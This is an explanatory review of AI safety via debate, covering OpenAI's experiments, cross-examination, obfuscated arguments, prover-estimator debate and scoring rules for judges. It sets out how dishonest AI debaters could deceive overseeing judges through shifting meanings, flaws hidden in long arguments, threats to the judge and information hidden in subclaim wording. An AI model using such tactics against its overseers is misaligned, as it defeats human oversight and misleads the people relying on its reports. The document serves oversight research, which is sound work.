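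The resulting verdict can feel unsatisfying. Barnes told Filan that a judge who has read the transcript doesn't necessarily see why the winning answer is correct, only that it is correct if all the unchallenged claims are true. The experiments assumed that judges would follow the instructions, but Barnes worried that a persuasive debater could talk them out of it. In an example Barnes called silly, the debater tells the judge that the judge will suffer horribly for choosing the other side.

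### When the assumption is false

In these experiments the assumption was true because the team had assigned one person to be honest. In training, two AI debaters could both lie. The *Writeup* argues that this would not change the best strategy, provided judges prefer an honest debater to any dishonest one more than half the time.

Suppose an honest debater beats a liar 60% of the time. If Alice and Bob both lie, at least one of them wins no more than half their debates and could raise that to 60% by becoming honest. If only Alice lies, she wins 40% and could raise that to 50% by becoming honest too. Mutual honesty is therefore the only case in which neither debater could win more by switching. This holds even if the judge rules absurdly between two liars, since at least one of them would still do better by becoming honest.

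But untrained debaters don't start out playing optimally. The team worried that judges might reward complete honesty over lying without reliably rewarding a debater for becoming less dishonest. Training then couldn't move two lying debaters towards honesty in small steps. A commenter on the *Writeup* suggested that the more blatant liar would usually be caught first, which would push training towards honesty. This depends on judges punishing lies about minor points, and the commenter expected debaters to argue that those points were irrelevant.

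Honest mistakes can also mislead the judge. If both debaters believe the same false claim, neither objects to it, and under the rules the judge must treat undisputed claims as true. Two copies of one model are likely to share many of their mistakes.

The team was also fairly sure that its instruction about conceded objections was wrong. Suppose Bob has a 90% chance of winning, and Alice thinks of a false objection that would give her a 15% chance if the debate turned to it. She raises it because her current chance is only 10%. Bob's chance may drop to 85% if he disputes the objection, but he might keep an 88% chance if he concedes it and it does little damage to his case, so he concedes. The judge then concludes that the objection was probably sound, although Bob conceded only because disputing it was riskier. How judges should interpret a concession depends on when debaters concede, which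 depends on how judges interpret concessions, and the team had not found a way to work out both at once.

### Small steps can still be hard to judge

After debaters find the right step, the judge still has to assess it correctly. The research organisation Ought (2020) studied this separately from the OpenAI work. An expert read a film review by Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it that was clearly true or clearly false. The expert then supported the claim with subclaims, and each subclaim with quotations from the review. A second expert picked quotations that undermined each step. Participants judged a step without seeing the others, and Ought accepted the main claim only if every step passed.

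Participants who saw only the main claim were no better than chance at telling whether it was true. With subclaims and quotations, the method classified 69% of 49 claims correctly. It accepted 10 of the 24 true claims and only one of the 25 false ones. However, Ought already had the results when it chose the pass mark and how to combine several people's judgments of a step. With another setting, accuracy was 59%. Participants disagreed widely about the same steps, so the result depended heavily on these choices.

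Under the setting that gave 59%, nine false claims passed. In eight of them, participants had not noticed that necessary evidence was missing. Judges also struggled with words that meant something different in the full review. One claim was that a film featured a group of high-school activists, and the supporting quotations called them "kids" and "brats." The reviewer meant immature adults, but the signs of their real age were scattered through the review, and the second expert could reply only with short quotations. Unlike Ought's participants, OpenAI's debaters could explain an objection in their own words and their judges could look back at earlier rounds, but they still had the same difficulty with words.

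### Claims that change their meaning

Alice could avoid losing the debate about primes because "between 5 and 10" can be read to include or exclude 5. If it includes 5, her claim that there are two primes in that range is correct, because 5 and 7 both count. But she has then counted 5 twice, since it is also one of the three primes up to 5. She can include 5 when Bob challenges her count and leave it out when he challenges her addition.

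A dishonest debater can make an ambiguous claim X and argue that X implies the answer. One reading of X is true but doesn't imply the answer, and another implies the answer but is false. The debater uses the first reading when the opponent attacks X, and the second when the opponent attacks the implication. Philosophers call this the motte-and-bailey fallacy. Narrowing a debate to one claim makes the trick easier, because the judge loses much of the context that would show what X means.

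The team encountered the problem in a debate about an iceberg that floats in a tub and contains a large air bubble. The dishonest debater argued that when the air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower and its displacement increases, so the water spills over. A floating object displaces its own weight in water. For illustration, suppose the iceberg weighs 900 kilograms and so displaces 900 litres, of which ice takes up 800 and trapped air 100. Air weighs almost nothing, so the iceberg still displaces 900 litres after the air escapes, with ice now taking up all of that volume. The ice displaces 100 litres more than before, but the total has not changed, so no water spills.

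The phrase "the iceberg" can mean the ice alone or the ice and the air together. If Bob denies that the displacement increases, Alice says she meant the ice alone. If he denies that the water spills over, she switches to the ice and air together, because an increase in their displacement would push water out. Bob can try to explain the switch to the judge, but he has very few characters to do it in. The team found that such explanations did not work reliably, even though volume and displacement are fairly simple ideas. Judges also can't just rule against anyone who says something ambiguous, because with so little space honest debaters are ambiguous too.

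### Questions to an earlier copy

The remedy was cross-examination. After Alice makes a statement, the system saves a copy of her. Bob can later ask this copy what she meant, in up to 200 characters, and show the answer to the judge as part of his argument. The copy doesn't know how the debate has continued, so it can't choose the meaning that would now help Alice most.

In the iceberg debate, Bob asks whether "displacement" refers to the ice alone or to the ice and air. If the copy says the ice alone, he attacks the step from greater displacement to spilled water. If it says both, he attacks the claim that the displacement increases. If he asks several times and the copies give different answers, he can show the judge the contradiction. To pick the right part of the argument to attack, Bob also needs to know how the copy will answer. The team therefore wanted both debaters to be copies of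 one model, and Barnes told Filan that they would also share activations, the network's internal values as it runs.

A copy could also refuse to answer, or say that neither meaning is right. The team hoped that Bob could then rephrase the question and, if necessary, quote the evasions to the judge. They reasoned that Alice must eventually say something specific to support her answer, and that Bob can hold her to it. The *Writeup* concedes that some mixture of evasion and inconsistency might still defeat cross-examination.

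In the primes example, Bob asks what "between 5 and 10" means, and Alice's copy answers that it means greater than 5 and no greater than 10. Under that definition, her count of two is wrong, so Bob challenges it. If the copy had included 5, he would have challenged her addition instead.

The *Writeup* cites a proof that cross-examination also extends what debate can decide in theory, from PSPACE in Irving and colleagues' result to NEXP. NEXP is the class of questions for which a correct "yes" has a proof, possibly exponentially long, that a computer can check in exponential time.

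Alice might claim a false result for a computation with $2^n$ steps, where the computer's memory at any one step is too large to fit in the whole transcript. She can describe the memory at the halfway point only vaguely, and after another split, her descriptions of the start, middle and end of the disputed stretch are all vague. Many readings of the middle may fit the start and many others may fit the end, though none fits both, so Bob can't show which half contains the error.

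With cross-examination, Bob can ask copies of Alice from the start of the debate about any single bit of memory at any step. If they answer consistently, she has in effect committed to the entire computation without anyone writing it down. That computation must contain at least one wrong step, which Bob can find by repeatedly halving the range of steps. The judge then reads only the few bits that the step changes. If Alice alters one of them to make the step look valid, Bob can ask an early copy for that bit and show that the answers conflict. This result, like the original, assumes debaters with unlimited computing power.

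People can't be copied, so the team had to approximate cross-examination in its experiments. In one version, if Alice gives an answer that Bob didn't expect, the debaters go back to the round in which she made the statement, fix its meaning, and replay the debate from there. This requires good faith, since a losing debater could keep sending the debate back. Another version, untested when the *Writeup* appeared, uses teams of two. If Bob suspects that Alice has changed her meaning, her partner reads the debate only up to the original statement and answers the same question. Bob's partner then sees both answers, and Bob's team wins if his partner correctly guesses which came from Alice's partner. A commenter pointed out that a blind guess succeeds half the time, so any team that expects to lose should make this accusation at once.

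Cross-examination may also cause trouble in AI training. A dishonest debater benefits when its answers agree with those of its other copies but its opponent, which is yet another copy, can't predict them. The researchers compared this to two teams playing rock-paper-scissors in which partners must make the same move but can't coordinate in secret. They thought this game probably had no equilibrium. This would be a problem for the argument that judges can safely assume one debater is honest, because that argument depends on training settling into optimal play.

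### Changes to the rules in 2020

*Debate update*, a December 2020 report by Barnes and Christiano, describes further weaknesses the team found. In some dishonest arguments, every claim was correct but the overall impression was misleading. Bob had no false claim to attack, so the team added a question to each round about which answer was better given everything both sides had said. Some claims also have no clear truth value, such as "The King of France is bald", since France has no king. The team therefore stopped asking judges whether claims were true and instead asked them which of two answers to a question was better.

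The rule for choosing where to continue the debate also needed work. When it picked between the debaters' preferences at random, Alice could return to the same question every time she got to choose, and the debate might never end. The solution was to make debaters give up a small part of their score to choose. Suppose a win is worth 20 points and each choice takes away one. If Bob needs six choices to reach Alice's error, he loses six points and wins 20. If Bob has made no error, Alice can keep giving up points without finding anything that would win them back. If neither debater is willing to give up points, the debate ends. Barnes told Filan that without this penalty, a dishonest debater could always force a draw by steering the debate to some pointless question, and a method that mostly produces draws would be useless.

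By August 2020 the team was again using judges from Mechanical Turk, but now screened them and gave them five minutes to judge only the final round. Barnes and Christiano report that judges had to answer all five critical reasoning questions correctly and get at least one easy physics problem wrong. This kept out careless judges and those who might solve the puzzles unaided. In *Looking for adversarial collaborators to test our Debate protocol*, Barnes asked for people skilled at argument and deception to play the dishonest side against trained honest debaters.

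Neither the *Writeup* nor *Debate update* reports how often judges were right under the new rules, so it is unclear whether their accuracy ever reached 90%. The evidence that cross-examination helped is the team's impression from several practical examples. Barnes and Christiano considered evasion and ambiguity solved by the end of 2020, but dishonest debaters could still make long arguments in which neither side could find the mistake.

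## Arguments with a flaw that nobody can locate

Recursion and Christiano's rule about silence both rely on the honest debater knowing which part to dispute. Bob always knows in the adding example, since he can add, but not when he faces what Barnes and Christiano called an obfuscated argument. He can tell that the conclusion is wrong, so some step must be wrong too, but he can only say that any particular step has a small chance of being the bad one.

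### How to hide one bad step

The simplest way to build such an argument uses formal logic. Alice wants to defend a claim F that both she and her opponent, Bob, know is false. She picks a statement A that neither can settle, for instance that the $10^{100}$th decimal digit of pi is even. She then claims that A is true and that A implies F. If A is true, the second claim is false, because a true statement can't imply a false one. If A is false, the first claim is false, but the second is true, because in logic a false statement implies anything. Exactly one of the two claims is therefore false, and Bob has a 50% chance of picking it.

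Suppose Bob disputes A. Alice chooses another unsettled statement B and claims that B implies A, and that "B implies A" implies A. If A is false, exactly one of these claims is false, and again Bob can't tell which. She can treat "A implies F" the same way. After ten rounds of splitting, her argument has 1,024 possible end points, one of which is false. Bob has to guess correctly ten times in a row to reach it, so he wins only $(1/2)^{10}$, or about 0.1%, of debates.

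The chance of finding the flaw rises very slowly as the judge checks more steps. A judge who examines 100 of the 1,024 end points at random has a 9.8% chance of finding the bad one. A 90% chance requires examining 922, and a judge who has time to do that has little need for a debate.

A judge would probably be suspicious of an argument about digits of pi. Barnes and Christiano's general method is harder to spot. Alice looks for a subclaim that an honest debater might plausibly make, that is probably true if her answer is right, and that has about a 50% chance of being true if her answer is wrong. She argues that the subclaim is true and that it supports her answer. After she does this many times, either she is defending something true or she has collected enough false premises to support almost anything.

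As far as the team could tell, this worked for every physics question it was studying. It wrote examples about an iceberg, a train on a circular track and a ball on a string. At the early splits, nobody could say which half contained the mistake, and the only apparent way to find it was to check every step. But the team built these examples itself and had not systematically asked other experts to find the flaws.

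### Why the judge cannot just punish it

RSA-2048 is a 617-digit number that is the product of two large primes. Bob shows that it has prime factors by running a standard test and proving that the test works. Alice says that it has no prime factors below some number X and none above it. She chose X so that a factor seems equally likely to be on either side. Bob knows that one of her claims is false, but he can't say which without making progress on factoring the number, which nobody knows how to do efficiently.

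Alice can make the same complaint about Bob's proof, so the judge now has two long arguments, each with an opponent who says it contains an error but can't say where. Every step the judge checks in Bob's argument will be correct, and so will almost every step in Alice's.

Suppose the judge thinks it equally likely that a 1,024-step argument is sound or that it contains one bad step. Checking a random step and finding it correct raises the chance that the argument is sound from 50% to 50.02%. After 100 correct steps, the chance is only 52.6%. If the judge accepts arguments unless someone shows a flaw, Alice's false argument nearly always passes. If the judge rejects arguments whenever someone alleges a flaw that nobody can locate, the judge will also reject Bob's sound proof and every other long argument that depends on all its steps.

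A judge who weighs the doubts about each step can still reject a long argument that is sound. If the judge is 99% sure of each step and the doubts are independent, they should give a sound argument of 30 steps a 74% chance of being right. For 1,024 steps, the chance is about 1 in 30,000. Barnes and Christiano wrote out parts of two honest physics arguments, and each had around 30 steps with less than half of it expanded. A judge often had to be at least 99% confident to favour the honest side at the end of a branch, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably unreasonable to ask.

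They did not expect the RSA example itself to defeat debate. Bob could explain that checking a proof about a test is much easier than factoring a huge number, so Alice should have found any error in his proof, whereas he could not be expected to find the one in hers. This is Christiano's inference from silence again, and it works as long as Bob can convince the judge that Alice could have found a flaw in his argument if there was one. In the physics debates, he might have only an intuition that she could, formed by seeing many similar problems. An obfuscated argument is also hard to recognize. It is long and doesn't match the way Alice reached her conclusion, but an honest argument can have both features, because experts have to spell out for a layperson what they grasped by intuition.

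This undercuts the complexity results, which assume debaters with unlimited computing power. If the debaters can run only for polynomial time, Barnes and Christiano write, the judge can trust only conclusions in a class called MA, which is far below PSPACE or NEXP. MA contains questions for which a correct "yes" has a proof short enough to write out in full and simple enough for a quick randomised check. In ordinary terms, experts can often be justifiably 90% sure of something without being able to write out, in a reasonable time, an argument that would justify the same confidence in a layperson.

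### Writing out the whole argument

Doubly-efficient debate avoids obfuscation by giving up recursion. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* illustrates this approach with a review of research on whether caffeine helps students learn. The instructions are to find the studies, discard any with clear methodological flaws, and combine the rest statistically. Deciding whether a flaw is "clear" takes human judgment, and a large review may need many such judgments.

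Alice writes out every step of the review, including her prediction of what a person would say whenever the instructions call for a judgment. Bob then points to one step he thinks is wrong. The judge looks at that step alone and asks a person at most one question about it. Alice cannot hide an error, because each step is small enough for Bob to predict the human answer himself. If the instructions take $T$ steps to carry out, the honest debater needs only slightly more computation than that (by a factor that grows with the logarithm of $T$), no matter how much the dishonest debater uses.

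The method also allows for people who don't always answer the same way. In that case, Alice predicts the probability of a "yes", and if Bob disputes her figure, the judge asks people the question several times to see whether it is close.

The drawback is the length of the transcript. An AI may have learned shortcuts that let it answer a question quickly, while a version with only human-sized steps might be as long as all the text it was trained on. Alice could instead write a short transcript with steps that only an AI can assess and expand just the one Bob disputes. But this recursion brings the problem back, because she can include many steps too hard for either debater and get one of them wrong. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* suggests letting Bob test whether she can really solve problems of that kind by giving her related ones to which he has secretly planted the answers.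 This test works only in some cases.

### Prover-estimator debate

*Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, June 2025) presented a different solution, in which Bob no longer has to find the flaw. He only has to say how likely each part of Alice's argument is to be true, and Alice has to show that he is wrong. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, July 2026) corrected an error in the main theorem of the first preprint.

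Suppose the question is whether most of nine studies are sound and show that a drug works. Six of them are and do, so the right answer is yes. With a single split, the debate goes like this:

1. Alice, the prover, answers yes. Bob, the estimator, gives a probability that yes is correct. A random draw turns his probability into a yes or a no, and Alice earns a small reward if it matches her answer.
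2. Alice says whether Bob's probability is too low, too high or about right. She then splits the question into nine, one for each study.
3. Bob gives probabilities for the nine answers, including how they depend on one another.
4. A second random draw, from these new probabilities, gives each study a yes or a no, and the majority gives an overall result of 1 or 0. Alice gains the gap between this result and Bob's original probability if she named the right direction, and loses it if she named the wrong one.
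5. Alice picks the study on which she thinks Bob is furthest from the truth, and again says in which direction.
6. The human judge decides whether that one study is sound and shows the effect. Alice gains or loses the gap between the judge's answer and Bob's probability for it.

Bob receives the negative of Alice's total. In a longer debate, steps 2 to 5 repeat with the chosen part as the new question. If $k$ counts the rounds still to come, $\hat p_k$ is Bob's probability for the current question, $v_k$ is the result that tests it, and $s_k$ is 1, −1 or 0 according to whether Alice called his probability too low, too high or about right, she receives

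$$r_k = \rho^{-k}\, s_k\,(v_k - \hat p_k).$$

The number $\rho$ measures how delicate an argument the protocol will accept. For six studies out of nine, $\rho$ is 3. The opening reward is then worth at most 1/9, the check on Bob's consistency at most 1/3, and the judge's decision at most 1. Later rounds count for more so that Alice can make up any earlier losses when she catches Bob out.

If Bob is honest and gives "yes" a probability of 100%, Alice receives 1/9, or about 0.11, and nothing after that. If he lies and says 10%, her opening reward falls to 0.01 on average. If he then admits that the six studies are good, his own probabilities imply a "yes", and she gains a third of the 90-point gap, which is 0.30. To stay consistent, he would have to falsely claim a 90% chance that at least two of the six are bad, which means giving at least one of them a probability of 70% or less of being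 good. Alice picks that one, the judge finds it good, and she still gains 0.30.

Now suppose Alice is lying. Her argument has 90 steps, all of which must hold, and one is wrong, but neither debater knows which. Bob gives her answer a probability of zero and each step a 1-in-90 chance of being the wrong one. Whichever step she picks, the judge will find it correct 89 times out of 90, and in an ordinary debate she would win each of those times. Here, if she has said that Bob's probability of the step being correct was too low, she gains 1/90 when the step is correct and loses 89/90 when it is wrong, so her average gain is zero. It is also zero if she says his probability was too high. Bob is therefore not penalized on average for not knowing which step is wrong, provided he reports his uncertainty accurately.

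The judge in this protocol decides only one small claim at the end and never has to declare the whole argument valid or invalid. The payoff from that decision depends on how far it departs from Bob's stated probability. The other payoffs come from comparing Bob's probabilities with each other.

### What the stability condition rules out

Alice can score poorly even when she is honest. Suppose all 90 of her steps are correct, and Bob again gives her true answer a probability of 10%. He justifies this by claiming a 90% chance that exactly one step is wrong, spread evenly so that each step has a 1% chance of being the wrong one. His probabilities are consistent, and when Alice picks a step and the judge finds it correct, she gains only 0.01. Her total is about 0.02, well below the 0.11 she would get with a more robust argument.

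The theorem therefore requires stability. An argument is $\rho$-stable if, whenever each part is wrong with probability at most $\varepsilon$, the conclusion changes with probability at most $\rho\varepsilon$. When six of nine studies support the drug, two of the six must be wrong before the majority flips, so $\rho$ is 3. If only five supported it, one mistake would flip the majority and $\rho$ would be 5. For the 90-step argument, $\rho$ is 90, and for a large literature in which two-thirds of studies agree, it is about 4.

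If Alice is honest and has a stable argument whose parts she can answer, she earns at least $1/\rho^{d+1}$ on average over a debate with $d$ splits, whatever Bob does. If she lies, Bob can keep her average reward close to zero even when her argument is unstable. An honest Alice needs only one stable argument for her answer, but if she has none, she loses even though her answer is correct. Brown-Cohen and Irving's post presents this as a loss of usefulness, not safety.

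Barnes, commenting on the post, praised the formal work but did not think it should change anyone's mind much about whether obfuscated arguments are a problem. A judge could always have avoided being fooled by rejecting any argument that might be obfuscated. The difficulty in 2020 was accepting the honest arguments that looked the same, and Barnes did not think the new protocol made this possible for the original examples. This seems right, because those physics arguments had many steps and a few errors were enough to invalidate them. Brown-Cohen and colleagues hope that the questions that matter fall into two groups, though nobody has shown that most questions do. Mathematical claims, which depend on every step, could go to a proof checker such as Lean, and debate could handle claims that rest on a lot of uncertain evidence.

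The guarantee also concerns averages over many questions, so the judge can't reliably tell from the payoff in a single debate who was right. The proof constructs a good strategy for Bob by starting with uniform guesses and correcting them whenever Alice has a systematic way to tell them from the truth. This takes a limited number of corrections, but making them requires knowing the true answers, so the proof shows that the strategy exists without giving a way to compute it. The bound on Bob's effort also includes a factor of $2^{3q}$, where $q$ is the number of parts in each split. For nine studies, that factor is about 134 million.

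### A first attempt at training

In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained language models to play the two roles, using questions from QuALITY, a multiple-choice reading test with passages several thousand words long. Alice and Bob were copies of a Llama model with one billion parameters, and Guan and Hou also tried versions with three and eight billion. No people took part. Two much stronger models, GPT-5-mini and Gemini Flash 2.0, judged each final claim by a majority vote over several checks.

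Training had little effect. Bob's accuracy in assessing subclaims stayed around 60%. Alice's average reward was mostly negative, and she barely changed from her starting model. In a sample debate with the three-billion-parameter model, her subclaims drifted from the claims they were meant to support, and Bob gave probabilities near 50% at every level even though he could read the passage.

Guan and Hou conclude that the incentives in the theory aren't automatically learnable by models, and they call the failure structural and not just a matter of scale. The limitations they list make that hard to establish. The models were tiny, the debates were shallow, and the AI judge's feedback was noisy. The rewards also differed from the protocol's, because Bob learned directly from the AI judge's labels on subclaims and part of Alice's reward depended on reaching correct final answers. Most importantly,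 the debates never tested obfuscation, because Alice could not produce a coherent argument in which to hide a flaw. The experiment shows that small models trained this way don't learn the game, but it leaves open whether the protocol would protect a judge from debaters that had learned it.

### How many checks the judge has to make

The number of human checks needed depends heavily on what the debaters can do. Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved a logarithmic bound in *Debate is efficient with your time*, which is already low. Doubly-efficient debate needs only one human answer, or a few if people's answers vary, but its debaters must write out and search the entire argument.

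When nobody can locate the flaw and the argument is too long to write out, the debate has to be run repeatedly. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* handles this case with a simpler protocol for the same stable arguments. Alice splits her claim into parts and says which are true. If Bob objects that the split is too sensitive to small errors, she loses at once. Otherwise he picks a part at random, using probabilities calculated from the structure of the argument, so he doesn't need any idea which parts are false.

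Suppose Alice claims that two-thirds of the papers in a field support her, but at most half do. Then she has falsely listed at least a sixth of all the papers as supporting her. If Bob picks a paper at random from her list, he has at least a 1-in-4 chance of choosing a falsely listed one. If she claims only 50 papers out of 99, as few as one may be falsely listed, and he might have to check all 50 to find it. He therefore objects to the split instead.

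The chance of catching a lie is at least $1/\rho$ at each level and $1/\rho^d$ over $d$ levels. With three levels of 99 papers and $\rho = 4$, that minimum is 1 in 64. At that rate, the developers would have to run 191 debates, each ending in one human check, for a 95% chance of catching Alice at least once. Checking every branch would take 99 × 99 × 99, or about 970,000 checks.

No other set of rules can do much better on such arguments. The paper proves that any method that uses human judgment only as a source of answers to questions needs at least $(1-2\varepsilon)\rho^d$ answers to keep its error rate down to $\varepsilon$. With a 5% error rate and the same three levels, that is 58 answers. To use fewer, designers would need to know something about how human judgments relate to each other, as well as what those judgments are.

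### When the judge gets a check wrong

All these counts assume that the human answer is correct. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* does not make that assumption, but it considers a person questioning a single AI rather than a debate.

The person checks one detail of a claim at a time. They reject the claim as soon as a check fails, accept it once enough checks have passed, and reject it by default if they run out of rounds. Whoever sets up the review must supply two limits for each round: how often a check would pass a false claim, and how often the person carries out the check wrongly. Given these, the paper proves that the chance of ever accepting a false claim stays below a chosen level, whatever the AI does. A true claim is accepted with a probability of at least

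$$\prod_{t=1}^{n} a_t h_t,$$

where $a_t$ is the chance that the AI answers adequately in round $t$ and $h_t$ is the chance that the person checks the answer correctly.

When a review ends at the first failed check, false alarms do far more damage than oversights. One of the paper's examples is a conference schedule that is supposed to have no clashes. Suppose it has to meet 20 requirements and violates one. Someone who checks a random requirement each time and never makes a mistake needs 59 checks to bring the chance of missing the violation below 5%. If they overlook a real clash one time in ten, they need 66. But if they also see a clash where there is none in 1% of checks, a schedule with no clashes passes all 66 checks only 52% of the time.

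The 191 debates about papers have the same weakness. If one lost debate were enough to reject Alice's answer, a judge who wrongly failed 1% of good claims would reject an honest Alice 85% of the time. The verdicts would still be of some use for training, which depends on the average result. An honest Alice would lose 1% of her debates and a dishonest one about 2.5%. A judge who erred more often on honest claims than on dishonest ones could erase that small difference.

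Smaller checks may be more reliable, but a person with limited time can give each one less attention. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* works out when splitting a check is worthwhile. Its example is checking the product of two large matrices (grids of numbers). Instead of redoing the whole multiplication, a person can multiply both sides of the equation by a random list of zeros and ones and compare the results. A wrong product passes this test at most half the time, so its chance of passing five such tests is at most 1 in 32. In the example, five tests meet the paper's targets, while direct multiplication with the same total effort does not. But the figures for mental effort are assumptions, and the paper's simulations used AI models in both roles, so the real error rates of human checkers remain unknown. Ought's participants disagreed widely about the same small steps, so their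 error rates were probably far above 1%.

Random slips are also easier to deal with, because asking several people reduces them, but that doesn't help with a mistake they all make. Suppose most of the nine drug studies have a flaw that human judges never notice, and Alice claims that most are sound. If Bob gives the studies honest low probabilities, the judge accepts the one Alice picks and she gets nearly the full reward of 1. If he predicts the judge's mistake and gives them high probabilities, they contradict his low opening estimate and she gets 1/3. His best choice is to agree with her false answer from the start, which earns her 1/9, the same as she would get for telling the truth.

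A commenter on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post raised this problem, and Irving agreed that it was a big issue. He described debate as a fast way to evaluate a huge computation that people could in principle check branch by branch. If biased judges would reach the wrong answer even after checking every branch, reaching it faster doesn't help. Irving's example was AI safety research. Many organisations plan to use AI systems for this work under some form of scalable oversight, and people love to be optimistic about new safety schemes.

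The same requirement applies to any safety case, a structured argument that a particular system is safe to use. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, by Buhl, Pfau, Hilton and Irving (2025), outlines how theory and experiments on debate might together support one. Brown-Cohen and colleagues say the sketch still has many gaps, and single out systematic errors in human input and the possibility that debaters will hide information in the wording of their subclaims. A developer relying on such a case would therefore need evidence about which mistakes judges share, as well as how often they make them.

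## Win-or-lose verdicts, probabilities and scores

The form of a judge's verdict affects how much damage the judge's mistakes do, what the judge has reason to report, and what the debaters have reason to argue. Some researchers ask the judge to name a winner or state a probability. In prover-estimator debate, Brown-Cohen and colleagues ask the judge only for a yes or no about one small claim, and a debater supplies the probabilities.

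### What the judge is asked to decide

The simplest verdict names a winner, which forces the judge to reward one debater even if both arguments are bad. Judging each argument "valid" or "invalid" allows both to fail. A three-way verdict adds a tie, which spares an undecided judge from guessing, but a losing debater can then aim for a tie. A probability shows both which debater the judge favors and how sure the judge is. Points on several criteria show what the judge thought of each part of a debater's performance.

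The judge also needs to know which question the verdict answers. Suppose a list of numbers adds up to 91, Alice says 92 and Bob says 95. If the judge must decide whether either answer is true, both debaters fail. If the judge must pick the better answer, Alice wins because she is closer. If the judge must decide who argued better, Bob may win if he replied to every objection and Alice ignored one. In 2020, OpenAI's team switched from asking whether an answer was true to asking which answer was better. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, an AI judge rules only on whether Alice's final answer is correct, so she can win with faulty reasoning. Michael and colleagues had human judges estimate which of two answers the question's author had marked as correct.

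Tournament judges decide who argued better, and *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* (2025) used a jury of AI models to do the same. Under the debate rules, dropped arguments counted as conceded, and the debaters were told that the judge would ignore style. The jury was unanimous in only 38.3% of its decisions. There was no ground truth about who had argued better, so nobody could check which jurors were right, and the paper's main findings did not rely on the jury.

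### Paying the judge when the answer is known

A probability is a useful verdict only if the judge reports what they believe. Experimenters who know the correct answer can encourage this with a proper scoring rule, a payment formula under which a judge earns the most, on average, by reporting their belief. Let $p$ be the probability the judge gave to the answer that turns out to be correct. Under the Brier rule, the judge loses $(1-p)^2$. Under the logarithmic rule, the judge receives $\log_2 p$, which is zero if the judge was certain and right, and negative otherwise.

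Suppose a judge thinks there is a 70% chance that Alice is right. A judge who reports 0.7 loses 0.09 if she is right and 0.49 if she is wrong, so the expected Brier loss is

$$0.7 \times 0.3^2 + 0.3 \times 0.7^2 = 0.21.$$

A judge who claims to be certain that Alice is right loses 0 70% of the time and 1 the other 30%, for an expected loss of 0.30. More generally, a judge who believes $q$ and reports $r$ expects to lose $q(1-q) + (r-q)^2$. The first term doesn't depend on the report, so the expected loss is smallest when the judge reports $q$.

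A simpler rule would pay the judge £1 multiplied by $p$, the probability given to the correct answer. The honest judge then expects 0.7 × £0.70 + 0.3 × £0.30 = £0.58, but a judge who claims certainty expects £0.70. Under this rule, judges earn the most on average by claiming certainty about whichever answer seems likelier, which turns the probability back into a binary verdict. A fixed prize for picking the right winner rewards the judge for picking the likelier answer but not for reporting how much likelier it is.

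The Brier and logarithmic rules differ mainly in how heavily they penalize confident mistakes. Under the Brier rule, a judge who gives the correct answer a probability of 1% loses 0.98, and one who gives it 0.1% loses only slightly more, 0.998. Under the logarithmic rule, their scores are −6.6 and −10.0, and a judge who gives the correct answer 0% scores minus infinity. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery, 2025) therefore uses logarithms in its mathematics but Brier scores in its experiments, which had AI judges.

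Michael and colleagues used the logarithmic rule with people. A judge who chose to continue the debate $t$ times scored

$$\log_2 p - 0.05\,t.$$

The second term gives judges a reason to stop once they are unlikely to learn much from another round. It doesn't depend on the reported probability, so judges have the same reason to report honestly. For a judge who is 90% sure, another round is worth the penalty if they can expect it to raise their confidence to 92%. Judges still often stopped too early, perhaps because reading another round took effort that the formula left out. They earned an hourly wage regardless of their scores, and the incentive to score well was a leaderboard of average scores.

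These guarantees assume that the judge cares only about the average payment. A judge who believes 0.7 but dislikes risk may report 0.5, because that fixes the Brier loss at 0.25 whoever is right. *The Binarized Scoring Rule* addresses this by making the score determine the judge's chance of winning a fixed prize. In a version based on the Brier rule, the judge wins if the squared error is smaller than a random number between 0 and 1. A judge who believes 0.7 has a 79% chance of the prize after reporting 0.7, a 75% chance after reporting 0.5 and a 70% chance after claiming certainty. Because an honest report gives the best chance of winning, any judge who wants the prize has reason to report honestly, whatever their attitude to risk.

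But people don't necessarily respond to this rule as the theory predicts. Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022), in *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, found that telling participants about the rule's incentives led to more false reports, mostly too close to the middle of the scale. The working paper, *Belief Elicitation* (2020), gives error rates above 40% when the incentives were fully explained, and only 15% of participants consistently told the truth. Participants were most honest when the experimenters withheld the figures for the incentives. *Replication Report of "Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility"* confirms the bias towards the middle, but it reanalyses the original data rather than testing new participants.

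None of these people were judging debates, but the results raise a doubt about the screen that Michael and colleagues gave their judges. To help judges choose their probabilities, it showed the score they would get for each answer if that answer proved correct. The experiments of Danz and colleagues suggest that seeing such numbers can also distort the probabilities people report. Their participants faced a different scoring rule, so it is unclear whether the debate judges were affected. If they were, a judge who was 90% sure might have reported 70%, and a debater paid according to that report would have earned less for a convincing argument.

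### When nobody knows the answer

Outside experiments, debates usually have no answer key. Economists have studied how to pay people for honest reports without one, mostly by comparing one person's report with other people's. In *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, Lehmann (2024) reviewed more than 25 such schemes and concluded that nobody should adopt them yet. Many make honesty an equilibrium in theory, but the evidence that they make people more honest is limited and generally weak. Most are also so complicated that participants can't tell how their answers affect their pay.

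The simplest scheme pays people when their reports match. Lehmann gives the example of someone who recognises an animal in a picture as an Iberian lynx but labels it "lynx" because that is what they expect others to write. Similarly, a debate judge who notices that Alice has counted the number 5 twice, but expects the other judges to miss it, would earn more by voting for Alice.

Judges could also agree without reading the debate. Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016), in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, point out that students grading each other's essays can see length, formatting and how common grammatical errors are at a glance. If everyone grades by length, everyone agrees and nobody has to think about the essay. Gao and colleagues proved that if a scheme bases pay only on people's reports, and its designer doesn't know in advance how their impressions are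 distributed, it can't guarantee that careful, honest reports always earn the most. Kong and Schoenebeck (2016), in *Equilibrium Selection in Information Elicitation without Verification via Information Monotonicity*, proved a related limit for a large class of schemes: honest reports can never earn strictly more than every arrangement in which people swap the labels. If every judge swaps "Alice" and "Bob", their reports match just as well.

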